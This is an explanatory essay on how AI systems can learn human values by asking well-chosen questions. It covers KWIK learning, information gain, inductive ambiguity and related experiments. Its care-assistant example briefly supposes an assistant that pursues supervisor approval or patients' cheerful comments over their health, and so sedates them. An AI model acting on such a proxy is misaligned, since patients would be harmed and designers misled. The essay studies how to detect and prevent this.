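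In a comment below the post, she gives an example with four hypotheses: cancer is good, cancer is bad, QALYs are good, and QALYs are bad. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by the person's health.

| Question to the programmer | Answer | Hypotheses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Is removing a tumour good? | Yes | Cancer is bad; QALYs are good |
| Is killing everyone good? | No | QALYs are good |

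Killing everyone would eliminate cancer, so a system whose only goal was to eliminate cancer would predict the answer "yes" to the second question. Programmers would be unlikely to include such a case in a training set because the answer is too obvious. The system finds the case by looking for differences between its hypotheses, so nobody has to think of it beforehand.

Another commenter objected that "killing everyone" is a very high-level and ambiguous concept, and Taylor agreed. The method assumes that people and the system can describe situations in shared terms, but people might not be able to understand a powerful system's model of the world.

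Sometimes no question splits the hypotheses evenly. Suppose the right rule for the care assistant is "maximise welfare", and its rivals are "maximise welfare except in room 1", "maximise welfare except in room 2", and so on up to room 1,000. A question about room 17 rules out only the rival about room 17, so the assistant needs 1,000 questions instead of 10. Taylor considers this a serious problem that could arise for a learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. She suggests that the learner might favour the plain rule because it has a shorter description, but she doesn't know whether that would work. An assistant that favoured the plain rule strongly enough could stop asking immediately, but it would accept a small chance of doing the wrong thing in one room.

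The assistant could also ask about exceptions directly, for example, "Is there any room where you would not want me to maximise welfare?" One honest "no" would replace 1,000 separate answers. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, mention work by Beygelzimer and others, who showed that letting a learner request counterexamples to a hypothesis can sometimes speed up learning exponentially. But the person has to understand a hypothesis well enough to think of an exception to it, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that more complex systems may need hypotheses that are easier for people to inspect.

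### Saying "I don't know"

A system also has to act between questions, while several hypotheses remain. Li, Littman and Walsh's 2008 framework, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, gives it a strict rule. The learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and answers only if they all give the same answer. Otherwise it says it doesn't know, and a person can supply the answer. It may say it doesn't know only a limited number of times. Under certain conditions, it never makes a serious mistake.

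With a finite list of *N* hypotheses and reliable answers, the KWIK learner outputs "I don't know" at most *N* − 1 times, because it does so only when at least two remaining hypotheses differ, and each answer it then receives removes at least one. That is at most twice for the care assistant's three rules, but up to 999 times for 1,000 hypotheses, compared with 10 well-chosen questions. The learner may need more answers because it has to take cases as they come, and a case might separate only one hypothesis from all the others.

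An infinite set of hypotheses can still be manageable if they have a simple form. In the care assistant's reward function, *R* = α*w* + β*s* + γ*a*, the three weights could be any numbers. Suppose that people now give each outcome an exact score instead of comparing two outcomes, and that the cases arrive in this order:

| Outcome | (*w*, *s*, *a*) | What the assistant does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
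| Pain relief on time | 1, 1, 1 | Asks | 10 |
| Treatment, chart unread | 1, 0, 0 | Asks | 10 |
| Sedation, chart unread | 0, 1, 1 | Calculates 10 − 10 | 0 |
| Treatment, chart read | 1, 0, 1 | Asks | 10 |
| Sedation, chart read | 0, 1, 0 | Calculates 10 − 10 | 0 |

The assistant can work out a score for sedation without having seen one. Sedation with the chart unread has the features of timely pain relief minus those of the treatment, so its score must be the score for timely pain relief minus the score for the treatment. After three answers, the assistant knows that α = 10, β = 0 and γ = 0. Finding three weights never takes more than three questions, provided the scores are exact and the reward function has this form.

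Real values are unlikely to be this simple. Taylor and colleagues say that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists or linear functions with few weights, and that the guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is right. Szita and Szepesvári developed a version that tolerates some violations of this assumption, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of weights. If the number doubled with each extra weight, a function with 20 weights could need about a million labels.

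A KWIK learner's usefulness also depends on which hypotheses are on its list of plausible ones. A commenter on Taylor's post suspected that this choice was "doing a huge amount of the work". If the list includes every contrived rival, some rival will give a different answer in almost every case, so the learner will keep asking and never act. If the list is too short, the learner may act confidently when it should have asked.

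Conformal prediction is a less strict way to flag doubtful cases. For each case it produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. If the set contains both "treat" and "sedate", the system can flag the case as ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues think this is not enough for their purposes, because it requires new cases to resemble old ones and because even one error in the other 5% could be highly undesirable.

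### Which question comes first?

People have limited time to answer questions, so a system should ask the most useful ones first. If it considers some hypotheses more probable than others, counting how many each answer removes isn't enough. A common alternative is to choose the question with the highest mutual information, also called information gain, which is the amount the answer is expected to reveal about which hypothesis is right:

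information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the hypothesis).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For possible answers with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. The first term in the information gain is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the learner knew the right hypothesis, because people make mistakes.

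Suppose the care assistant assigns a probability of 1/4 to welfare, 1/2 to stated satisfaction and 1/4 to approval. It can ask what to do when the supervisor has read the drug chart, where welfare and approval favour treatment and satisfaction favours sedation. Or it can ask what to do when she hasn't read it, where only welfare favours treatment.

If people always answer correctly, the second term is zero. The assistant expects "treat" and "sedate" to be equally likely answers when the supervisor has read the chart, so that question is worth 1 bit. When she hasn't read it, the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, and the question is worth

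−(¼ log₂ ¼ + ¾ log₂ ¾) = 0.81 bits.

If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, their errors have an entropy of 0.47 bits, which we subtract from the entropy of the answer. The question about the chart that the supervisor has read then gives an expected 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. For the unread chart, the chance of hearing "treat" is ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.3, so the answer has an entropy of 0.88 bits and the question gives an expected 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits.

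The difference affects how many questions the assistant needs to ask. If people never make mistakes and the assistant starts with the question worth 1 bit, it has a 1/2 chance of identifying the rule after one question and otherwise needs one more, for an average of 1.5 questions. If it starts with the question worth 0.81 bits, it has only a 1/4 chance of finishing after one question, and the average is 1.75.

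*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) discusses several other criteria. (An acquisition function is the formula a learner uses to rank its possible questions.) One of them, volume removal, favours the question whose answer will remove the most from the learner's beliefs. One can measure this by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the chance it gives to the answer received, adding up the results, and subtracting the total from 1. With 10% errors, the question about the chart the supervisor has read removes 0.5 whichever answer comes back. The question about the unread chart removes 0.7 if the answer is "treat" but only 0.3 if it is "sedate", so it removes less in the worst case.

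Slips can make this measure misleading. If the assistant offers someone two identical options, the person can only pick at random, so every hypothesis gives each answer a chance of one half, and either answer removes 0.5. By this measure, the pointless question is as good as the best question in the example. But its information gain is zero, because the answer's 1 bit of entropy comes entirely from the random pick.

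Information gain can also lead a system to ask questions that don't affect what it should do. Suppose the assistant has time for one question before it must treat or sedate a patient whose chart the supervisor hasn't read. Asking about a chart she has read would give it more information, but if the answer is "treat", the assistant still has to choose between welfare and approval, which call for different actions for this patient. If it asks about the unread chart instead, "treat" leaves only welfare, while "sedate" leaves satisfaction and approval, which both favour sedation, so the assistant doesn't need to know which of the two is right.

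Ellis and colleagues let designers build this consideration into the choice of question. The designers first choose a function *f*(*R*, *R*′) that measures how similar two reward functions are in the ways that matter. The learner then picks the question that is expected to leave it with the most similar set of reward functions. It does this by maximising

the sum, over the possible answers *q*, of average[P(*q* | *R*) × P(*q* | *R*′) × *f*(*R*, *R*′)] / P(*q*),

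where the average is over pairs of reward functions drawn at random from the learner's current beliefs. For the care assistant, let *f* be 1 if two rules choose the same action for the patient with the unread chart, and 0 if they don't. The expression then gives the chance that two rules drawn from the assistant's beliefs after the answer will agree about this patient. Before any question, the chance is (¼)² + (¾)² = 62.5%.

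| Criterion, with 10% wrong answers | Chart read | Chart unread | Two identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.41 bits | 0 bits |
| Least volume that an answer can remove | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that two rules agree about the patient | 70.5% | 83.9% | 62.5% |

Only the last criterion selects the question that bears most directly on the decision. Ellis and colleagues use three versions of *f*. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers from people, and the second checks whether they rank courses of events in the same way. The third uses a distance measure called EPIC, which ignores harmless differences such as potential shaping. Information gain is a special case of their formula.

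Designers can also calculate *f* for the situation where they will use the system, even if the questions are about a different situation. In one simulation, a robot arm learns where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The questions are about one make of arm, but the reward function has to work for another, so the method favours questions whose answers matter for the second arm. Similarly, the care assistant could learn from questions about ordinary patients, favouring those that help with unusual patients. But its designers would have to describe the unusual cases well enough to calculate *f*.

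Another criterion is the size of the worst possible mistake. Ellis and colleagues describe a maximum-regret method that searches for two probable reward functions where the best plan for each scores badly under the other. The person then chooses between the two plans. This method suits a system that only needs to find the best plan, but the system must be able to compute the best plan for any reward function, which is often impractical.

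These methods usually choose one question at a time, because planning a whole series takes too much computation. Ellis and colleagues prove that if each question tends to help less than the one before, in a precise mathematical sense, their one-step method achieves at least about 63% of the improvement that the best series would. They acknowledge that the usual criteria don't meet this condition. Their method also needs a probability distribution over reward functions, and they leave the extension to large neural networks for later work.

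### Noticing a second idea

A system can ask very efficient questions that still fail to separate the hypotheses that matter. *Inductive ambiguity*, from Arbital, a former website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates this with the tank parable. In its version, the tanks appear in the sunny photographs, so the network first learns to classify bright pictures as the ones with tanks. To find out how bright a picture has to be, it shows the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness and asks whether they contain tanks. The user has no idea what is going on and answers "no" each time, so the network learns that a tank picture has to be very bright.

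Suppose the network's hypotheses place the boundary somewhere between 30% and 80% brightness. If it queries the midpoint of the remaining range each time, every answer provides 1 bit of information, and ten answers narrow the range to about 0.05 percentage points. But the network will have learned nothing about tanks, because all its hypotheses are about brightness. Information gain depends on the hypotheses a learner has, so it can't show that an important one is missing.

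Arbital calls the missing skill inductive ambiguity identification, which means noticing that the training data fits more than one idea the user could plausibly have meant. Someone looking at the photographs might think of tanks, sunny days and bright pictures, and ask which one the user meant. To refine a boundary, the learner searches for a number within a known range, but to come up with a second idea, it has to find another way of describing the same photographs. A care assistant that is refining a boundary might ask how many minutes late pain relief can be, but it would need a second idea to ask whether a patient's comments matter once the patient is sedated.

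Some systems can represent a possible ambiguity directly. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian tank classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter. Since the training photographs don't settle the value of that variable, the classifier would automatically become unsure about a tank in unusual weather. But it's difficult to give the classifier the right variables. Ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident.

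A system that looks for every possible ambiguity has the opposite problem, because it may ask many irrelevant questions before an important one. Soares, who wants a value learner to ask about the gaps in its training data, imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation. It asks whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest. In the example of the happy-looking shapes, people find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the system may not.

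Information gain alone doesn't prevent this. If the system gives each feature an even chance of mattering, questions about wind and brains are worth 1 bit each. There are also likely to be many more features like wind. If the system gave wind only a 1% chance of mattering, the question about wind would be worth 0.08 bits and could wait. Soares suggests that the system could get such probabilities from its knowledge of people. A good enough model of humans may already contain the information that they care more about brains than about wind. The hard part would be designing the system to use that information in exactly the right way.

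A system could also choose what to ask about first by considering how bad a mistake would be. If only human shapes and smiles matter, the best plan may be to build vast numbers of animatronics, but if brains matter, that plan is worthless. Few plans would change as much depending on whether the wind matters. A system that looked for its worst possible mistakes would therefore have reason to ask about brains early, as long as it had thought of both hypotheses and could work out what each would lead it to do.

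In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that a moderately sophisticated system could work out what was going on in the tank case and predict what a person would say when shown two ways of classifying a new picture. He saw motivation as the main problem, and thought designers should build systems that respect people's preferences about when to ask for clarification. Someone replying in the thread agreed that earlier lessons can guide later ones, but pointed out that this doesn't help a system that is still using the same kind of learning to find out what a "user" is or wants. For example, a care assistant already committed to approval would have no reason to ask which rule its designers meant, even if it could list all three.

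### Producing rivals on purpose

Arbital lists several ways a learner might find a second hypothesis. It could try a narrower rule than the one it has learned, such as "a tank on a sunny day" instead of "a bright picture". It could also generate random examples of its rule and compare them with the real ones. Random bright pixels look nothing like photographs of tanks in a forest, so the photographs evidently have more in common than brightness. But the photographs all contain trees as well as tanks, so the comparison would show that the rule is missing something but wouldn't identify what it is.

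The learner could also remove the rule it has learned and try to fit the labels again. If it can still fit them without using brightness, it has found a second hypothesis. Casademunt and colleagues removed concepts they already knew were unwanted. A search for rivals would instead remove whatever the network had learned first, and could keep removing concepts until the network could no longer fit the labels.

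*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) develops a method that first looks for several different meanings the labels could have, then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. The method needs unlabelled examples from the situation where people will use the system, and the extra labels are for a small number of these examples.

A simple way to produce different meanings is to train two classifiers together. Both must fit the labelled examples, and they receive a penalty if their answers on the unlabelled examples depend on each other. The training process tries to minimise

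errors on labelled examples + λ × mutual information between the two classifiers' answers on unlabelled examples,

where λ is a number that sets how strongly the penalty counts. Mutual information again measures how much one answer reveals about another, but here both answers come from classifiers.

Suppose the unlabelled photographs include equal numbers of tanks in sunshine, tanks under cloud, empty woods in sunshine and empty woods under cloud. If both classifiers detect brightness, each answer reveals the other and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one detects tanks and the other detects brightness, the mutual information is zero. The penalty thus pushes them towards different features. Rewarding the classifiers simply for disagreeing could fail, because one might reverse the other's answer on every new photograph. Each answer would still reveal the other, so the mutual information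 would remain 1 bit.

Once the classifiers disagree, a person labels a photograph of a tank under cloud or of empty woods in sunshine. One correct label shows which classifier has the intended meaning. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports that the method automatically found meaningful, complementary features.

Unlike the reward models in Berant's ensembles, which differ mostly by chance, classifiers trained this way differ by design where the unlabelled examples allow it. If all the new photographs of tanks were sunny and all those of empty woods were cloudy, the two classifiers could not fit the labels and still disagree about the new photographs. The care assistant's designers would therefore need records of patients who felt better while getting sicker, though the records could be unlabelled. No such records exist for Soares's animatronics, so a system would have to construct examples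 of them.

With only two classifiers, the care assistant might find that satisfaction and approval can differ but miss welfare. Adding more makes it more likely to find the intended rule, but also more likely to find meaningless differences like those involving the wind.

### Are values too complex for this?

Questions are most useful when an answer about one situation also reveals something about others. If human values were a long list of unrelated preferences, the system might need a separate question for each, as with the exceptions for 1,000 rooms. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes the value generalisation problem, which is how to predict the rest of someone's values from a limited sample. He explains why people think the problem may be intractable at scale, then argues that it isn't.

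People value fast cars, burgers, free speech, national holidays and the survival of the tiger, and it's hard to find a few principles that would generate such a list. They also have many values they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. They are less reliable for highly personal situations and useless for events without precedent. The problem gets worse as a system becomes more powerful, because the system can affect more outcomes that people have never said anything about.

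Against this, he points out that people often predict the values of strangers. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom either. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion threatens it. People value many things because of their effects on something more basic, so someone who knows the basic values can work out many of the others. de Font-Reaulx proposes the formula

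*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over everything *x* that *o* affects.

Here *V*(*o*) is the total value of an outcome *o* to a person, *r*(*o*) is the value *o* has for its own sake, and Impact(*o*, *x*) is the expected value *o* adds by making *x* more or less likely.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact of the vaccine is then

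(0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6.

If she believed she was immune anyway, the impact would be zero. A reward function that merely gives 6 points to being vaccinated predicts the same choice today, but it doesn't represent her reason for making it. De Font-Reaulx thinks value learning has neglected this structure because researchers usually represent values as a single score for each outcome.

A system could use this structure to choose its questions. "Would you want the vaccine if you were already immune?" separates someone who values vaccination for its own sake from someone who only wants to avoid the flu. The answer also helps predict what she would think of washing her hands, wearing a mask or taking a drug that nobody has invented yet. The care assistant could ask, "Would a patient's comments still matter if you already knew how healthy the patient was?" The answer would show whether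 stated satisfaction matters in itself or only as a sign of health. Questions about reasons may therefore reveal more than questions about one case after another.

De Font-Reaulx makes a philosophical argument and cites neuroscience findings that people's brains compute expected value in roughly this way. He doesn't test a system that learns values by his method. His argument is most convincing for outcomes that would damage nearly everything people care about, such as an unprecedented catastrophe. A system could predict that people would want to prevent the catastrophe without knowing anyone's opinion of it.

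It helps less when basic values conflict. The care assistant may know exactly how the sedative will affect a patient's health and comfort, but not how much comfort the patient would give up for health. The argument also doesn't show how many things people value for their own sake. A system could reasonably ask about five such values, and perhaps fifty, but if there are thousands that depend on personal circumstances, most of the original problem remains.

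To infer a person's basic values from their choices, a system also needs a good account of what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If he misread it, a system that assumes he read it correctly could infer that he likes salty food and would enjoy olives, and both inferences would rest on the same mistake.

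## How well has asking questions worked in experiments?

In most experiments on active querying, a program answers the questions. Researchers choose a reward function, hide it from the learner, and have the program pick whichever option scores higher, often with some random errors. Because they know the hidden reward function, they can measure how close the learner gets to it. Using a program also makes it easy to repeat the experiment many times. But the program never gets bored or misreads a question, and its errors often follow the same formula that is built into the learner. Real people answer more slowly, and experiments with them are harder to score because nobody can look up their true reward function.

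To show that choosing questions helps, researchers have to compare the chosen questions with the same number of random ones, because a system that learns well from its own questions might have learned just as well from any others.

### The 2017 experiments

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learned how people want a car to drive by showing them two possible drives and asking which was better. The system constructed the drives itself, with other moving agents on the road, and chose the pair whose answer would remove the most volume from its set of hypotheses. It reached the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct their own. Measuring this requires knowing the desired reward function in advance, so Sadigh and colleagues then tried the method on real people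 in a user study.

The same year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied comparisons to much harder tasks, with neural networks and no hand-written features. An agent practised a task while a second network learned a reward function from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors read a short description of the task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, taking 3–5 seconds over each pair.

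On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. People's answers ranged from half as efficient as answers simulated by a program to equally efficient, depending on the task. On one task, people's answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On most of seven Atari games, people's answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's answers were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or worked at an uneven pace that bunched their labels together. Each result with people came from a single run.

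These results show that a system can learn a task from people's comparisons, but not whether it helps to choose which comparisons to ask for. Christiano and colleagues tested that only with simulated answers. Their system trained three reward models on different samples of the answers so far. It then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and selected those on which the three models' predictions differed most. Compared with using random pairs, this method gave mixed results, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

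They call disagreement a crude approximation of uncertainty. The results may have been poor because tiny differences between the models can make them rank two almost equally good clips differently, even though asking about those clips reveals little. The models may also share a mistake, as the members of Berant's ensembles did, and then they won't disagree about it.

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the system asked all its questions at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent pursued that part. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. Clips from an untrained agent contain few of the situations that a skilled agent reaches. As the agent improves, it causes its own distribution shift, so the system has to keep asking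 about its new behaviour. For the care assistant, this means that asking good questions before it starts work would not be enough.

### Asking about what earlier teaching left unclear

People often teach some parts of a task better than others. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use questions to try to fill such gaps in the teaching.

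The robot scores a route by a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the laptop and from the person, and has to learn the weights. It starts with beliefs about the weights from the person's demonstrations. Those beliefs can be wrong about a feature the person neglected, but an ordinary active learner still relies on them to choose its questions. Suppose careless demonstrations leave the robot 95% sure that the person doesn't mind having the mug close by. If answers are error-free, asking about this would gain only 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit at even odds, so the robot may ask about something else first.

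Merker and colleagues therefore edit the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. They use an earlier method of theirs to detect, from how the demonstrations vary, which features the person controlled carefully and which the person neglected. They also use a language model to identify irrelevant features from the task description, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot keeps its beliefs about the carefully controlled features, discards those about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then picks questions by information gain as usual, which leads it to ask about the neglected features. It can also explain which features it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on those.

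The researchers first tested this with simulated answers in two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. Four features mattered in each scene, and the researchers made each feature and each pair of features unclear in turn, which gave 20 set-ups. They then measured the true quality of the routes the robot ranked highest. On average, the edited beliefs beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the stove set-ups.

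The standard method also chose its questions by information gain, so these figures compare two active learning methods. Much of the improvement seems to come from discarding misleading evidence. When the robot corrected its beliefs only about the irrelevant features, it did better than the standard method but worse than with the full correction. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards accurate information and does worse until people's answers replace it.

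Twelve people then took part in a user study with the coffee scene. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and the person, and showed them three good routes. Each participant tried four versions of the system: with the edited beliefs, with explanations, with both, and with neither. In each version they answered ten questions about a robot that was unclear about the laptop and ten about one that was unclear about the person. Both the edited beliefs and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

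The explanations worked better with people than the simulation suggested. In the simulation, the standard method's performance levelled off lower with explanations than without them. The simulated answerer already weighed every feature correctly, so an explanation couldn't help it concentrate. The explanation only made it ignore every feature except the one it named, and the robot stopped learning how to balance them. People do get distracted, and the participants found the questions easier to answer with explanations and reported a lower workload. But one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to do the balancing personally. Participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations.

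In the hospital, an explanation such as "please concentrate on the patient's comfort" would help the care assistant learn whether comfort matters, but not how much health to give up for it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the unclear features become clear, but they leave this to later work.

The study shows that people can communicate an assigned goal to a robot with a few well-chosen questions. It doesn't test whether the robot could discover the participants' own values. The researchers gave the system the correct list of unclear features instead of having it detect them. All four versions chose their questions actively, so the study didn't compare active questions with random ones.

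### Answers from a crowd

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares chosen questions with random ones. Zhou and Biyik wanted to calculate information gain for neural networks, which requires an estimate of the uncertainty in the network's weights. A network has thousands of weights or more, and tracking the uncertainty in all of them takes too much computation. Their method tracks it along 200 directions in which the weights can change together, and updates the estimate after each answer.

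They tested this method and four others on 12 sets of recorded movements, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen, and a ball moving through mazes. Every method began with eight labelled comparisons and then asked 60 questions, chosen either by information gain or at random. A program answered using a known reward and got roughly 5–15% of the comparisons wrong. They based each method's score on how much probability its learned reward gave to the answers in a separate set of comparisons, measured over the whole series of questions.

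| How the method represents its uncertainty | Average advantage of chosen over random questions | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| A bell curve around one network's weights | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Many samples of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 200 directions of change (their own method) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with parts randomly switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

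A small *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such an advantage. Three of the five methods clearly gained from choosing their questions, but Zhou and Biyik conclude that their own method did only as well with chosen questions as with random ones. With chosen questions, it fitted the answers about as well as the method that samples the last layer, and took about 12 minutes to train instead of 780. It also scored 0.05 higher than the five separate networks when both chose their questions. Subtracting the scores suggests that it would still have beaten those networks by about 0.04 if it had asked random questions while they chose theirs. So a better way of learning from answers can improve results more than a better choice of questions.

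How the methods chose questions also mattered. When they chose by disagreement instead of information gain, neither of the two best methods did better than it did with random questions. This fits the mixed results that Christiano and colleagues had with disagreement.

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated answers with comparisons that other researchers had already collected from crowd workers. No method predicted these answers well. None did better with chosen questions than with random ones, not even the three that had done so with simulated answers.

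They think the likely reason is that the labels came from many people with different preferences, while all the methods assume a single set of values. A small example shows how this could hurt. Suppose a learner is deciding whether speed or safety matters more to "the" person answering, and it assumes that the person errs 10% of the time. Each answer then shifts the odds by a factor of 9. If half of the crowd prefers speed and half prefers safety, the answers are like coin tosses. After 33 answers for speed and 27 for safety, the learner will favour speed by

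9³³⁻²⁷ = 9⁶ ≈ 530,000 to 1,

although another 60 answers could easily have gone the other way. And while the answers roughly balance, the question keeps looking valuable, because the learner remains unsure. An active learner may therefore keep coming back to the subject on which the crowd is split, while one that asks at random also learns about subjects on which people agree.

Other differences between the experiments could have contributed. The program's mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learners also assumed, but people's mistakes may not. Questions chosen to be informative may also be hard for people to judge. With the crowd, the system could ask only about pairs that somebody had already labelled. Zhou and Biyik also ran the crowd experiment with 5 random starts per task instead of 12, which could hide a small advantage, though probably not one as large as the 0.12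 in the table. Having one person answer all the questions for a task would help separate these explanations. If the advantage of chosen questions then returned, disagreement within the crowd would be the likely cause.

Another reason for caution about the simulated results is that differences in how well the methods predicted answers hardly affected what agents did in these tasks. Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the learned rewards, and the agents performed about equally well whichever active method had produced the reward. They did as well as agents trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

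*LEMUR* (2026), which studies systems that learn several objectives at once from teachers who may disagree, also found only a modest benefit from choosing questions. It represents each teacher by a set of weights, and its standard version picks pairs of behaviour at random. A variant that drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and asked about those it was most uncertain about performed slightly better. The amount of behaviour each question covered made a bigger difference. Christiano and colleagues had similarly found that people's comparisons of longer clips were more useful per clip, though less useful per frame, and that the extra context could make Atari clips easier to compare.

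Better questions are also more valuable when answers cost more. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Halving the number of questions would have saved them little, but it would save much more if the answers came from nurses or surgeons who had to think about each case.

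### Questions about text

Text is an obvious place for active querying because language models learn from so many comparisons. Ellis and colleagues tested their criterion, which favours questions that affect what a system will do, on real writing from Reddit, in an artificial environment and with the simulated feeding robot.

Across these experiments, the method did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that carried over to new domains. The text was real, but a program answered the questions, with enough noise that about 95% of its choices matched the reward it was using. The experiment therefore tests whether a learner can recover a known reward for text. A person comparing two comments may notice sarcasm or a factual mistake that the reward can't represent.

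Language models can also help select questions and make them easier to answer, as they do in MAPLE, a system that Merker and colleagues mention. In their own method, the language model only filters out irrelevant features. That could be risky for the care assistant if the model filtered out a patient's comments, or everything except those comments, before anyone had been asked what mattered.

Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether their approach will work for reward models as large as those used with modern language models. Most of the reward models they tested had just two hidden layers of 64 units.

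### Testing a finished system

People can also ask a finished system what it would do. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test. The tester only needs to check that the system would always choose something that is best according to the tester's own values, which can take far fewer questions than finding out the system's exact reward function.

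For example, suppose the care assistant's designers know that it maximises a weighted sum of welfare, stated satisfaction and approval, but don't know the respective weights α, β and γ. They could test it with three questions.

| Question for the assistant | Right answer | What that answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relief on time, or two hours late? | On time | α + β + γ > 0 |
| Treatment or sedation, with the chart unread? | Treatment | α > β + γ |
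| Treatment or sedation, with the chart read? | Treatment | α + γ > β |

An assistant that maximises approval fails the second question, and one that maximises stated satisfaction fails the second and third. The designers don't need a fourth question about whether the assistant would help a patient who will complain anyway and whose recovery won't please the supervisor. The right answer implies that α > 0, which already follows from the first two inequalities in the table, since they add up to 2α > 0. Brown and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to shorten their tests. They can give a finished test to any system whose reward is built from the same features.

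They prove that such tests can be exact if the system acts rationally on a reward of this form and the tester knows their own reward function. In the most favourable case, the tester can build any environment and see everything the system would do there. Two environments are then enough to check whether the system will act nearly optimally in every environment with the same states and reward. Amin and Singh's method for learning a reward function needs more environments as the number of states grows.

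Because most people can't write down their reward function, Brown and colleagues ask a person to compare drives in a car simulation, then turn the answers into a test of whether other sets of reward weights agree with that person's. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these used only six questions, selected from 100 earlier comparisons. In a small pilot with labels from real people, the test was 72% accurate. The pilot is too preliminary to show why accuracy was lower, but mistakes in people's comparisons may have become mistakes in the answer key, so that the test failed some good systems or passed some bad ones.

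Even with a perfect answer key, the test has two limits. If the tester can only watch a system act, a right answer doesn't guarantee that the system will act the same way next time. The test also covers only the features on the list. An assistant that also favors keeping beds free would pass all three questions in the table if the options in each left the same number of beds free. It might later discharge a patient too early to free a bed.

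### Experiments with real rivals

None of these studies starts from rival hypotheses that are each correct about people. The robots in Merker and colleagues' study start with distance from a person as a feature that may matter, and have to learn how much it does. Brown and colleagues also assume a known list of features. The neural networks in the other studies can learn their own features, but the researchers score them against one hidden reward or a set of recorded answers. The researchers don't check whether a network has accurate accounts of two different things, such as what is good for people and what people approve of, or whether its questions distinguish between them.

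*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposes a type of question that comes closer. Its system asks the user to compare whole reward functions, chosen to reveal as much as possible about the true one. The care assistant could ask its designers to choose between "maximise welfare" and "maximise approval" in this way, but it would first have to produce both and describe them so that the designers could see the difference.

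If someone had already listed welfare, satisfaction and approval as features, the assistant would only need to learn their weights, and several of the methods above would apply directly. The methods have not been tested on a system that has learned all three features by itself, inside a network where nobody has labelled them. Simulated answerers are also a poor way to test the rest of the process, because a supervisor can be misled by a sedated patient's cheerful comments, while a program that answers according to welfare can't.

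A suitable experiment could start with a language model trained on comparisons in which the true answer is always the one that readers like best. The model would search its own representations for rules that fit those comparisons, construct cases where the rules give different answers, and ask real people about them. Researchers would then test whether it gave true answers or popular ones on new cases where the two conflict. They would need to compare it with a model that asked the same number of random questions, and with one that asked questions written by designers, who would have to think of the difference between true and popular answers themselves.

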